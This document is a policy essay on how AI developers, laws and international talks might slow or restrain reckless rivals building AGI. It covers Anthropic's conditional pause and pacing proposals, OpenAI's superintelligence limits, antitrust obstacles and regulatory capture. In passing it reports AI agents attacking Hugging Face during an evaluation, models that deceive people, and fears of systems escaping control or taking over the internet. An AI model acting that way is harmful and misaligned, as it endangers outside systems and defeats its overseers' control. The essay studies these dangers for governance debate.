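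The chip dispute continued alongside the talks, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures two days before the presidents met. Bessent said the military understanding was unrelated to competition, and that American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. That is close to Amodei's position, except that Washington is also negotiating with China.

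By early December the dialogue had lost some momentum. The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Before the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

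Senior Chinese experts do not want a general slowdown either. At the Hong Kong forum, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said "development is paramount". But he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Those are among the systems the MIRI researchers fear most, so the two sides may have more to discuss than the rejection of a slowdown suggests. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wants the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

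Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The trade truce between their countries runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, so they will have to divide their attention between tariffs and AI. If American officials learned that a Chinese company was about to finish an unsafe AGI, they could try to raise it through the incident channel. But neither government has said publicly that a training run would count as an incident before anything had gone wrong.

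## The case for agreements among developers and rules for the whole industry

The careless rival might also stop because it had promised to, or because its country's law required it. Supporters of this approach want a developer to change what other projects do only with those projects' consent or through legislation. They expect many developers to accept limits that also bind their competitors, since much of the hurry comes from fear of falling behind.

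### OpenAI's promise to help a leading project

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The promise is meant to keep the last stage of development from becoming a race with no time for safety. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

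If the rival in the example had made this promise and kept it, the careful company would have no reason to attack anyone. The rival's managers would have dropped their own project well before March and lent their engineers and computers to the careful company.

But the charter does not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", or specify who decides whether a project fits the description. The rival's managers could sincerely conclude that the company did not fit it. The charter also does not explain how anyone would estimate the chance of success, what assistance would include, or what OpenAI would do if two careful projects were equally close to building AGI. The clause does not cover a careless project that is in the lead, so OpenAI could keep racing against the kind of project that worries people most.

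It is doubtful whether the clause still guides the company. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, set out their views on competition and superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. They neither mention nor withdraw the clause. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they favour a competitive ecosystem over a race with a single winner. That preference is hard to reconcile with a promise to stop competing and help whoever is ahead.

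### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle, whatever its competitors did. A rewritten policy took effect in February 2026, and Semafor reported that under it Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In June, Anthropic said it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The legal researcher Nicholas Felstead examines this conditional pause in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) and quotes Anthropic's reasons for it. Anthropic argues that a company that stops alone changes who is in front but doesn't give society a way to decide what should happen next, and that everyone may be less safe if the least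 cautious developers then catch up.

The example supports this reasoning. If the careful company had paused in February, the rival would still have finished in September, and nobody would have had a safe AGI by then.

Anthropic says a useful pause would need several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause settled none of this. Felstead points out that it attracted tens of thousands of signatures but that no laboratory paused.

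*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, calls the conditional pause a pledge that Anthropic will never have to keep, because at least one rival will always refuse. This is a fair criticism of a promise that depends on everybody. If five developers made the promise and each had an independent 90% chance of honouring it, the chance that all five would do so is only 59%. The promise still has some use, because it shows governments and competitors what Anthropic would want in return for stopping. If they offered it, Anthropic would have to stop or explain why not, though its wording, "we expect that we would", is weaker than a firm commitment.

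### From testing products to slowing research

Anthropic also wants laws, because a law can bind a developer that refuses to make any promise. In June 2026 Amodei proposed compulsory testing by a qualified outsider for models trained with more than a set amount of computing. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could accelerate any of these dangers. A government agency could do the testing or license private organisations to do it. The government could block a model's release only if it found an unacceptable risk in one of these four areas, and there would be safeguards against political favouritism.

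These rules govern release, so they would come too late for some dangers. The rival's system could escape or attack outsiders while its makers were still testing it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any customer was involved.

The next proposals therefore deal with development. In July, people with quite different reasons for worry signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". One signatory, whom Zvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40%. This signatory disliked the letter's talk of realising AI's potential, and thought preventing mass deaths was a much more pressing reason to act. Signatories whose reasons differ this much would probably also disagree about how slow development needs to be.

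Amodei (2026) took up the letter's phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

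He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous agents. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can now study this behavior. He believes developers could greatly reduce the danger if slowing down gained them a year or two and they spent it on alignment.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. Each leading developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check its training methods as well as its finished models. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic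 co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei did not want to wait for legislation before starting on the second, because laws take time and companies can set standards together in the meantime.

### Amodei's proposals of 30 November

Amodei (2026) is more specific in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he wants American law to slow the leading developers down. He still calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and expects AI to bring great benefits. He also believes that people can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

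He asks for five things:

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they begin training a new leading model or using one internally, and would publish serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. Developers would wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. Models that reach set levels of capability would need safety and security measures to match.

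The government could block a model's training and its use inside the company, as well as its release. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's condition that officials follow a well-defined procedure, to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions. Anthropic faced such a decision in June, when it had to switch off two models because of a letter that gave no specific reasons.

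The waiting period would start at about 60 to 90 days, and an agency could make it much longer. Amodei wants it to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which no human takes part or understands what is happening. He says AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the evaluation group METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

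Suppose a new model lets a company do research twice as fast as the old one did. During a 60-day wait, the company works at the old speed and does research that would have taken 30 days with the new model, so it loses 30 days. If the new model speeds research up by only 10%, the company loses between five and six days. The rule slows a company most when AI is speeding up its research most, which is when the danger Amodei describes would be closest.

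Under this rule, the company that finishes a safe AGI in March could not use it to design a better one until May or June. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports narrow exceptions for work that makes AI safer or more secure, so the company could use the AGI for that straight away.

Anthropic is applying a shorter version to itself. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable. It has also delayed the first and longest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve the model's alignment. If it is not satisfied by January, it will wait longer. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety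 and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continue.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, used a model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate how much time each measure would gain.

| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A wait of 60 to 90 days, by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
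| A wait of 14 days, throughout the period of fast progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of very wide distributions, and the first row is based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland expects the six-week training delay to push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks his model slightly underestimates this effect.

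Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both men may be right, since a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead while hardly changing when the world gets a dangerous system. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, was nearly speechless at the 14-day offer. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes there will be six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic. Waiting 14 days for each would add up to 12 weeks, but would delay the research by less than that because it would continue with older models.

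Lifland is more positive about the experiment, because it lets a company practise a method that might later apply to everyone, and for longer. He would rather limit the computing developers may use for AI research than make them prove that each model is safe. Amodei considered such a limit and preferred capability thresholds set by a regulator. Inspectors can measure computing, but nobody yet has a reliable way to prove that a very capable system is safe. However, the limit would hold back careful developers as much as careless ones.

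### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman published their statement a few hours after Amodei's essay. They want to limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and to raise the limit as safeguards improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going past each threshold.

The limit would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because they think humans could still lose control of it. This view is stricter than the one behind most plans for a safe AGI. If they are right, the careful company's success in March would not entitle it to keep making its system more powerful, whatever the rival was doing.

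They propose to measure progress mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that gives every correct piece a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of eight. A perfect predictor would score one, so lower is better.

OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and will publish its own results. However, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. A developer can also train a model to carry out long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity alone could allow a dangerous agent. OpenAI would use other tests as well.

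The first threshold would depend on whether people can reliably monitor what a model is doing. NDTV Profit reports that this has become harder as models have grown more capable. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. It says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other developers followed comparable standards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cites this disadvantage as a reason for common standards, since a careful developer would then fall less far behind its competitors.

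Altman and Brockman also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and they ask every other leading developer to say the same. Altman calls the limits a "high-level idea" and says the details will matter a lot.

### Who would enforce each proposal

| Proposal | What a developer would do | Who could make it comply |
|---|---|---|
| Assist clause, 2018 | Stop competing with a careful project close to AGI, and help it | OpenAI alone |
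| Conditional pause, June 2026 | Slow or stop if other leading developers verifiably do so | The other developers, by starting again if one cheats |
| Amodei's testing rules, June | Pass outside tests before release | A government that can block the release |
| Amodei's three steps, September | Admit evaluators and keep to shared limits | Evaluators could report a breach, but only a law could punish it |
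| Amodei's five principles, November | Assess risks, pass tests, wait, and match safeguards to capability | A government that can block training, internal use and release |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November | Keep a new model out of capability research for two weeks | Anthropic alone |
| OpenAI's limits, November | Prove that safeguards are adequate before each threshold | Nobody named |

The two statements of 30 November differ most on enforcement. Amodei says only a law can make everyone comply. As UA.News observes, Altman and Brockman do not explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that crossed a threshold without permission. OpenAI does give governments the main role in *a blueprint for a federal framework*, which argues that democratic processes, rather than any single laboratory, should decide the pace of AI.

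The existing commitments are hard for outsiders to check. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its training run, and the company itself decides which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. Tech Trenches accepts that there probably was a delay, because Anthropic's stock-market prospectus in October had already mentioned one of more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences.

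Evaluators inside the company could settle such questions if they had enough access. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting them in but says neither company has given them full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that mandatory risk reports would restrain a developer that only wanted to meet the letter of the law. By his account, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept another as its real policy.

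Even a compulsory test can be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that would make developers submit models to CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so the rule's strength would depend on the centre's staff and equipment. Because there are about five leading developers to examine, the institute thinks the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

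Amodei's rules would avoid the first weakness, because the government could say no, but they would still need officials who can judge a system that its own makers may not understand. Lifland sees no way to avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so poor, but would rather the government made them, because companies cannot accurately weigh the public's interest against their own.

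Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the rules. This would leave a second check in place if Congress wrote a weak law. Critics who suspect Anthropic of writing rules to suit itself point to a draft bill that it had promoted in Congress and that leaked in October. An Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

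### Why competitors may not be free to slow down together

An agreement among developers faces a legal problem in the United States even if they all want it and can check that everyone complies. Felstead explains why:

1. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade.
2. For most agreements between competitors, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.
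3. Some agreements are so likely to be harmful that courts condemn them "per se", without listening to any justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example.
4. In a joint pause, competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. A court could see this as a limit on output.

Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. An association of engineers once banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that lower prices would lead to dangerous work. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Congress had decided that competition produces better results, so the engineers could not justify their ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

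Felstead sees some room to argue that AI is different, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the actual loss, class actions, and state prosecutors who need not follow federal policy. These risks may keep the company out of an agreement that a court would eventually have allowed.

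The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes four versions of a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that shows dangerous capabilities in tests, and others stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. In the first, each developer decides for itself under public pressure, so there is no agreement and little legal risk. In the second, developers all agree to pause under set conditions, which carries the most risk. In the third, they use a single auditor and pause based on its test results. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause, which mostly removes the competition problem because the developers are obeying a law rather than conspiring.

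Features like firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause trustworthy, but they are also the best evidence of an unlawful agreement. A vague understanding would carry less legal risk but do much less to deter cheating.

Cooperation on research is easier to defend under antitrust law than a pause. Since 1984, a federal statute has required courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Two companies that worked together on detecting deception in models could point to better products, and neither would have promised to produce less. In March, Felstead proposed in Lawfare that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issue guidance saying they would treat good-faith safety research this way, and suggested legal protection for responsible coordination. The two agencies have since requested public comment on collaboration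 between competitors, and several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work. Felstead wants any exemption to be narrow, so that developers cannot use it to hide ordinary collusion.

The September appeals led to a lawsuit. On 18 September four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want a jury trial, triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' fears are false.

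The plaintiffs base their case on the order of events, starting with Amodei's request for a waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The day after that, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply as proof that the companies went ahead anyway.

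No court has accepted these allegations on the strength of a news report. Lehane's statement seems the most damaging, but the companies have a much better defence if they were comparing safety methods than if they were discussing how fast to train. The plaintiffs must also show that they suffered harm, which may be difficult. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown. That record may help the companies in court, though it makes their calls for restraint less convincing.

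The complaint states that nobody had granted a waiver or passed an exemption when the plaintiffs filed it. Trump and his former adviser David Sacks were unsympathetic. Sacks said that a laboratory needs no permission to slow down. That is true of a company acting alone, but Amodei had asked about companies acting together.

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But a president's approval does not by itself make a joint slowdown lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge and tacit approval did not excuse oil companies' price-fixing, because Congress had not authorised it.

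### Developers outside the agreement

A voluntary agreement does not bind a company that refuses to sign, and may help it. If four leading developers slow down and a fifth does not, the fifth gains customers and staff, and the others come under pressure to abandon the agreement. Amodei hopes that competition can also spread responsible practices, in what he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times.

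Setting an example may well spread practices that take little effort or are popular with engineers. It is much less likely to persuade a company to give up months of progress. Zvi adds that by staying ahead to set an example, Anthropic also leads other developers to move faster. Amodei admits this tension but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy on balance.

American law could bind every developer in the United States, willing or not. It could also stop foreign companies from selling unsafe models there, but not from training them in their own countries. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead would allow several weeks of delay, and perhaps a few waiting periods of 60 to 90 days. He wants to protect it with chip controls, better security against theft, and measures against distillation, which means training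 a model on the outputs of a better one.

If Chinese developers depend heavily on copying, slower progress at the American frontier would slow them too. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if it is judged by whether Chinese companies would push the frontier much further after catching up. Nobody can be sure whether they would until they do catch up.

Lifland thinks a lead of this size is far too short. He expects researchers to need many years before they can align superintelligence with high confidence, so the American slowdown would end long before they had finished. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would restart research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and would then go as slowly as possible without losing.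 He thinks Amodei has not explained how a slowdown in one country could make the danger "very small".

Open-weight models are even harder to regulate, because nobody can enforce a waiting period on people who have downloaded the weights. Raschka estimated that these models are roughly three months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a developer that waited the full 90 days could start using its new model for research at about the time anyone could download one as good. The developer would keep some of its advantage, because it would still have far more chips than most of those people. A law could forbid American developers to publish dangerous weights, but many of the strongest open-weight models come from China.

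How much agreements and laws could do about the careless rival therefore depends mostly on where it is. If it were an American company and Amodei's rules were already in force, evaluators in its offices might see that its managers had skimped on safety, and the government could stop the training run before September. If the rival were abroad, the company with the safe AGI could offer its methods and ask the rival to wait, but neither American law nor any existing agreement would require the rival to do so.

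## The case for governing only one's own products

Some people think the careful company should not try to restrain the rival at all. It should make sure its own AGI works as intended, guard the weights and pay for any harm the system does. What happens in September would be up to the rival, its customers and its government.

David Sacks comes close to this view. The day after Amodei called for a slower race, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints. He supports any developer that holds back a model it finds frightening, but he rejects the idea that these two companies need outside evaluators to police the competitors behind them. He thinks the two companies already have good commercial reasons to be careful, because a model that enabled a damaging cyberattack could expose them to enormous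 claims, and customers avoid products that behave unpredictably.

Liability works less well for the largest dangers. It could not be enforced after human extinction, and even in a smaller disaster a company cannot pay more than it owns, so any damage beyond that amount costs it nothing extra.

Four arguments support leaving rivals alone, and a good reply to one may not answer the others.

### Nobody gave the company authority over its rivals

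A developer answers for its own system. Courts can fine it, customers can leave, and shareholders can replace its managers. A rival's staff and customers have no such power over the developer, especially if they live abroad. If the developer shut down a rival project that was in fact safe, they would bear the loss and could not vote out the people responsible.

Aidan Gomez of Cohere asked whether a few dominant Silicon Valley firms should define the rules for everyone. His question applies to written standards as well as to force, since a standard that three or four companies agree on in California may bind developers in countries that had no say in it.

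However, this argument only limits what a company may do. A legislature has the authority that a company lacks, so a developer can accept the argument and still ask for a law. The newsletter mtslive points out in *taxi driver* that without state action, the leading developers still make the decisions the state would otherwise face, while guessing how the public would react if they failed.

The company also has no mandate to expose strangers to the risks of its own AGI. If lack of consent rules out interfering with a rival, it presumably also counts against building something that could harm people who never agreed to it. Applied consistently, the argument might require public permission to build AGI, which is far more regulation than Sacks wants.

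A frontier developer also influences its rivals, whether it means to or not, because each model it releases gives them a reason to hurry and something to copy. This does not entitle it to coerce them, but it cannot avoid affecting other projects by attending only to its own products.

### A judge with money at stake

A company that calls a rival unsafe stands to gain if others believe it. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, days after filing confidentially to go public. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous.

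It matters who judges rival projects, because even a modest bias could lead to many wrong verdicts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all rival projects are unsafe and the company correctly recognises 95% of those, but also condemns half of the safe ones because its staff read every doubtful sign in their own favour. About 34% of the projects it condemned would then be safe. If an examiner with nothing to gain recognised the same share of unsafe projects but wrongly condemned only 10% of the safe ones, that figure would fall to about 10%.

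The economist Tyler Cowen thinks the bias has more to do with power than money. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (2026), he argues that Amodei, Altman and Musk each sincerely believe that the world will be better off if their own company wins, and that the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI. If he is right, their judgments can be biased even though they are sincere, and they might be less likely to notice that they are exaggerating than a chief executive who was only after money.

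Outside evaluators could help if they were independent. Sacks says that METR, the evaluation group Amodei suggested, is too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but that some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also says Anthropic will pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. An Anthropic rival that either evaluator judged unsafe could reasonably ask for a different one, though none of this shows that either has reached a wrong finding.

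In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander argues against the suspicion that AI companies invented the danger for profit. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 10% or higher. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the danger, and other researchers gave up valuable shares when they resigned. Amodei was debating the risk with Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

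This is good evidence that the general warning is sincere, and self-interest would not make it false. The doubters have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Yann LeCun, a famous researcher who says he is not worried, runs an AI company. But the survey is not evidence about whether a particular rival's system is unsafe. Someone can agree with Alexander about the danger and still refuse to let Anthropic decide which of its competitors is causing it.

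### Rules that shut out small firms and open models

Regulatory capture means that firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. The economist George Stigler explained it by unequal stakes which, as Fair Observer's *The Economist Has Mistaken Incumbents for Markets* summarises his theory, arise because a producer knows exactly what a licensing rule is worth to it and can afford a lobbyist, while each consumer loses too little to notice. Capture can happen without any official being corrupt. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never let a new company into the main American airline market.

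In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* links the charge to the company's support for SB 53, California's AI transparency law. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back it publicly. By August 2026 Sacks was comparing Amodei's plan for testing models to a motor vehicle office where every developer waits in line, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026). In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), the columnist Timothy Carney calls big business the father of the regulations and thinks "capture" is too weak a word when large firms propose the rules themselves.

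The economic argument is sound, though limited. An outside evaluation costing $10 million a year would take 2% of a company's revenue if it earns $500 million, but only 0.02% if it earns $50 billion. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) cites Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 admission that a large company has the resources to follow more rules.

Anthropic's answer is to exempt small firms. In an August 2026 post archived by the newsletter The Code, Amodei wrote that the company tries very hard to make proposals that slow frontier developers and give smaller ones an advantage. Its June framework applies only to companies that train very large models and have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The burden would be heaviest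 for a company that had just crossed these thresholds, so the rules might still protect the largest developers from their nearest challengers.

The exemption protects open models less. Many startups build on weights that a much larger company has published, and they would suffer if that company had to stop publishing them. A rule requiring every developer to be able to switch off its model would in effect forbid publishing the weights, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. Townhall's column names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose. The American Conservative suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to closed developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

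Supporters of open models also value them for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's profits. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Sacks helped write, praised them because startups can use them without depending on a closed supplier, and because businesses and governments can run them without sending sensitive data to anyone else. Giving up the developer's control makes these benefits possible, but it also makes misuse dangerous. A law restricting open models could protect both the public and Anthropic's market share.

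### The danger may be smaller than the warnings suggest

In May 2025 Sacks called loss of control over a superintelligence a legitimate worry, but said people were exaggerating it to a level "that there's simply no evidence for". A month later, according to FedScoop's *White House AI czar on race with China*, he argued that the United States would not have come to dominate the internet if it had approached it with the same fear and passed hundreds of rules. The comparison supports his case only if AI is about as dangerous as the internet was, which is the point in dispute.

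Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more careful case in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades. A laboratory may invent a method quickly, but companies have to build products around it, and hospitals and banks have to test those products and reorganise their work. Organisations usually adopt new technology most slowly where mistakes would be most dangerous. People would therefore see an AI fail at small tasks before they trusted it with large ones.

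Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that restrict who may build powerful AI. They argue that such limits need more and more intrusive enforcement as knowledge spreads and costs fall, and that they leave the world dependent on a few models, so a single flaw could affect everyone. They would rather make society resilient, for instance by improving defences against malicious emails and orders for dangerous DNA, whichever model helped the attacker. They regard estimates of the chance of extinction as too unreliable to justify drastic measures. Their policy resembles Vitalik Buterin's call for defence, although he is much more worried about AI than they are.

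The attack on Hugging Face is a difficult case for this view. Slow adoption protects people from an AI that can do harm only after customers install it, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test. The limited damage fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations better, and they could say that stronger defences would have prevented it.

If the danger is small, restraint would delay useful medicines and software for little benefit. Supporters of restraint reply that people can recover from a delay but not from extinction. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks extinction is at all likely. But restrictions can be hard to undo too, like the airline board's, which lasted 40 years.

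### The bill that Anthropic took to Congress

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately offering members of Congress a draft law on frontier AI. The draft would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would examine each developer regularly. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that developers could pay these evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

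Under the draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

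Many of the fiercest critics wanted stronger rules. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi argues that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety. He quotes several other people who read the text:

- Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker in key ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House. Because the government would not license the evaluators, he expected them to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least demanding audits.
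- Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, objected that state courts would lose their power to suspend a dangerous model, while a federal judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. He thought the public would be less safe than under existing law.
- Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, said the draft broke Anthropic's own rule from June, that Congress should override the states only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.
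- The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that Anthropic was above all afraid of a president who could shut it down at will.

Piper's explanation is plausible, because the government had forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June. Bullock also thought there could be a good reason to limit emergency powers that a president might abuse. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) adds that the draft left out other harms, such as fraud committed with AI.

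Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied within days. Zvi reproduces his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised to revise the section on state laws to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. He said the figures of 50 people and $1 billion came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. Anthropic was also working on stricter incident reports and on ways to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator.

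He promised less on blocking models. He agreed that the standard must not be so high that the government could never meet it, but he still wanted a court to decide. Zvi wants the government to block the model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI accidents may be irreversible.

Sacks and Zvi both accuse Anthropic of serving itself. Sacks expects its rules to be strict enough to crush competitors, whereas Zvi thinks its draft was too weak to restrain anyone, including Anthropic. Both would be capture in Stigler's sense. The draft's text supports Zvi's complaint better, because a company trying to shut out rivals would hardly make it so difficult to block rivals' models.

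### Telling capture from concern

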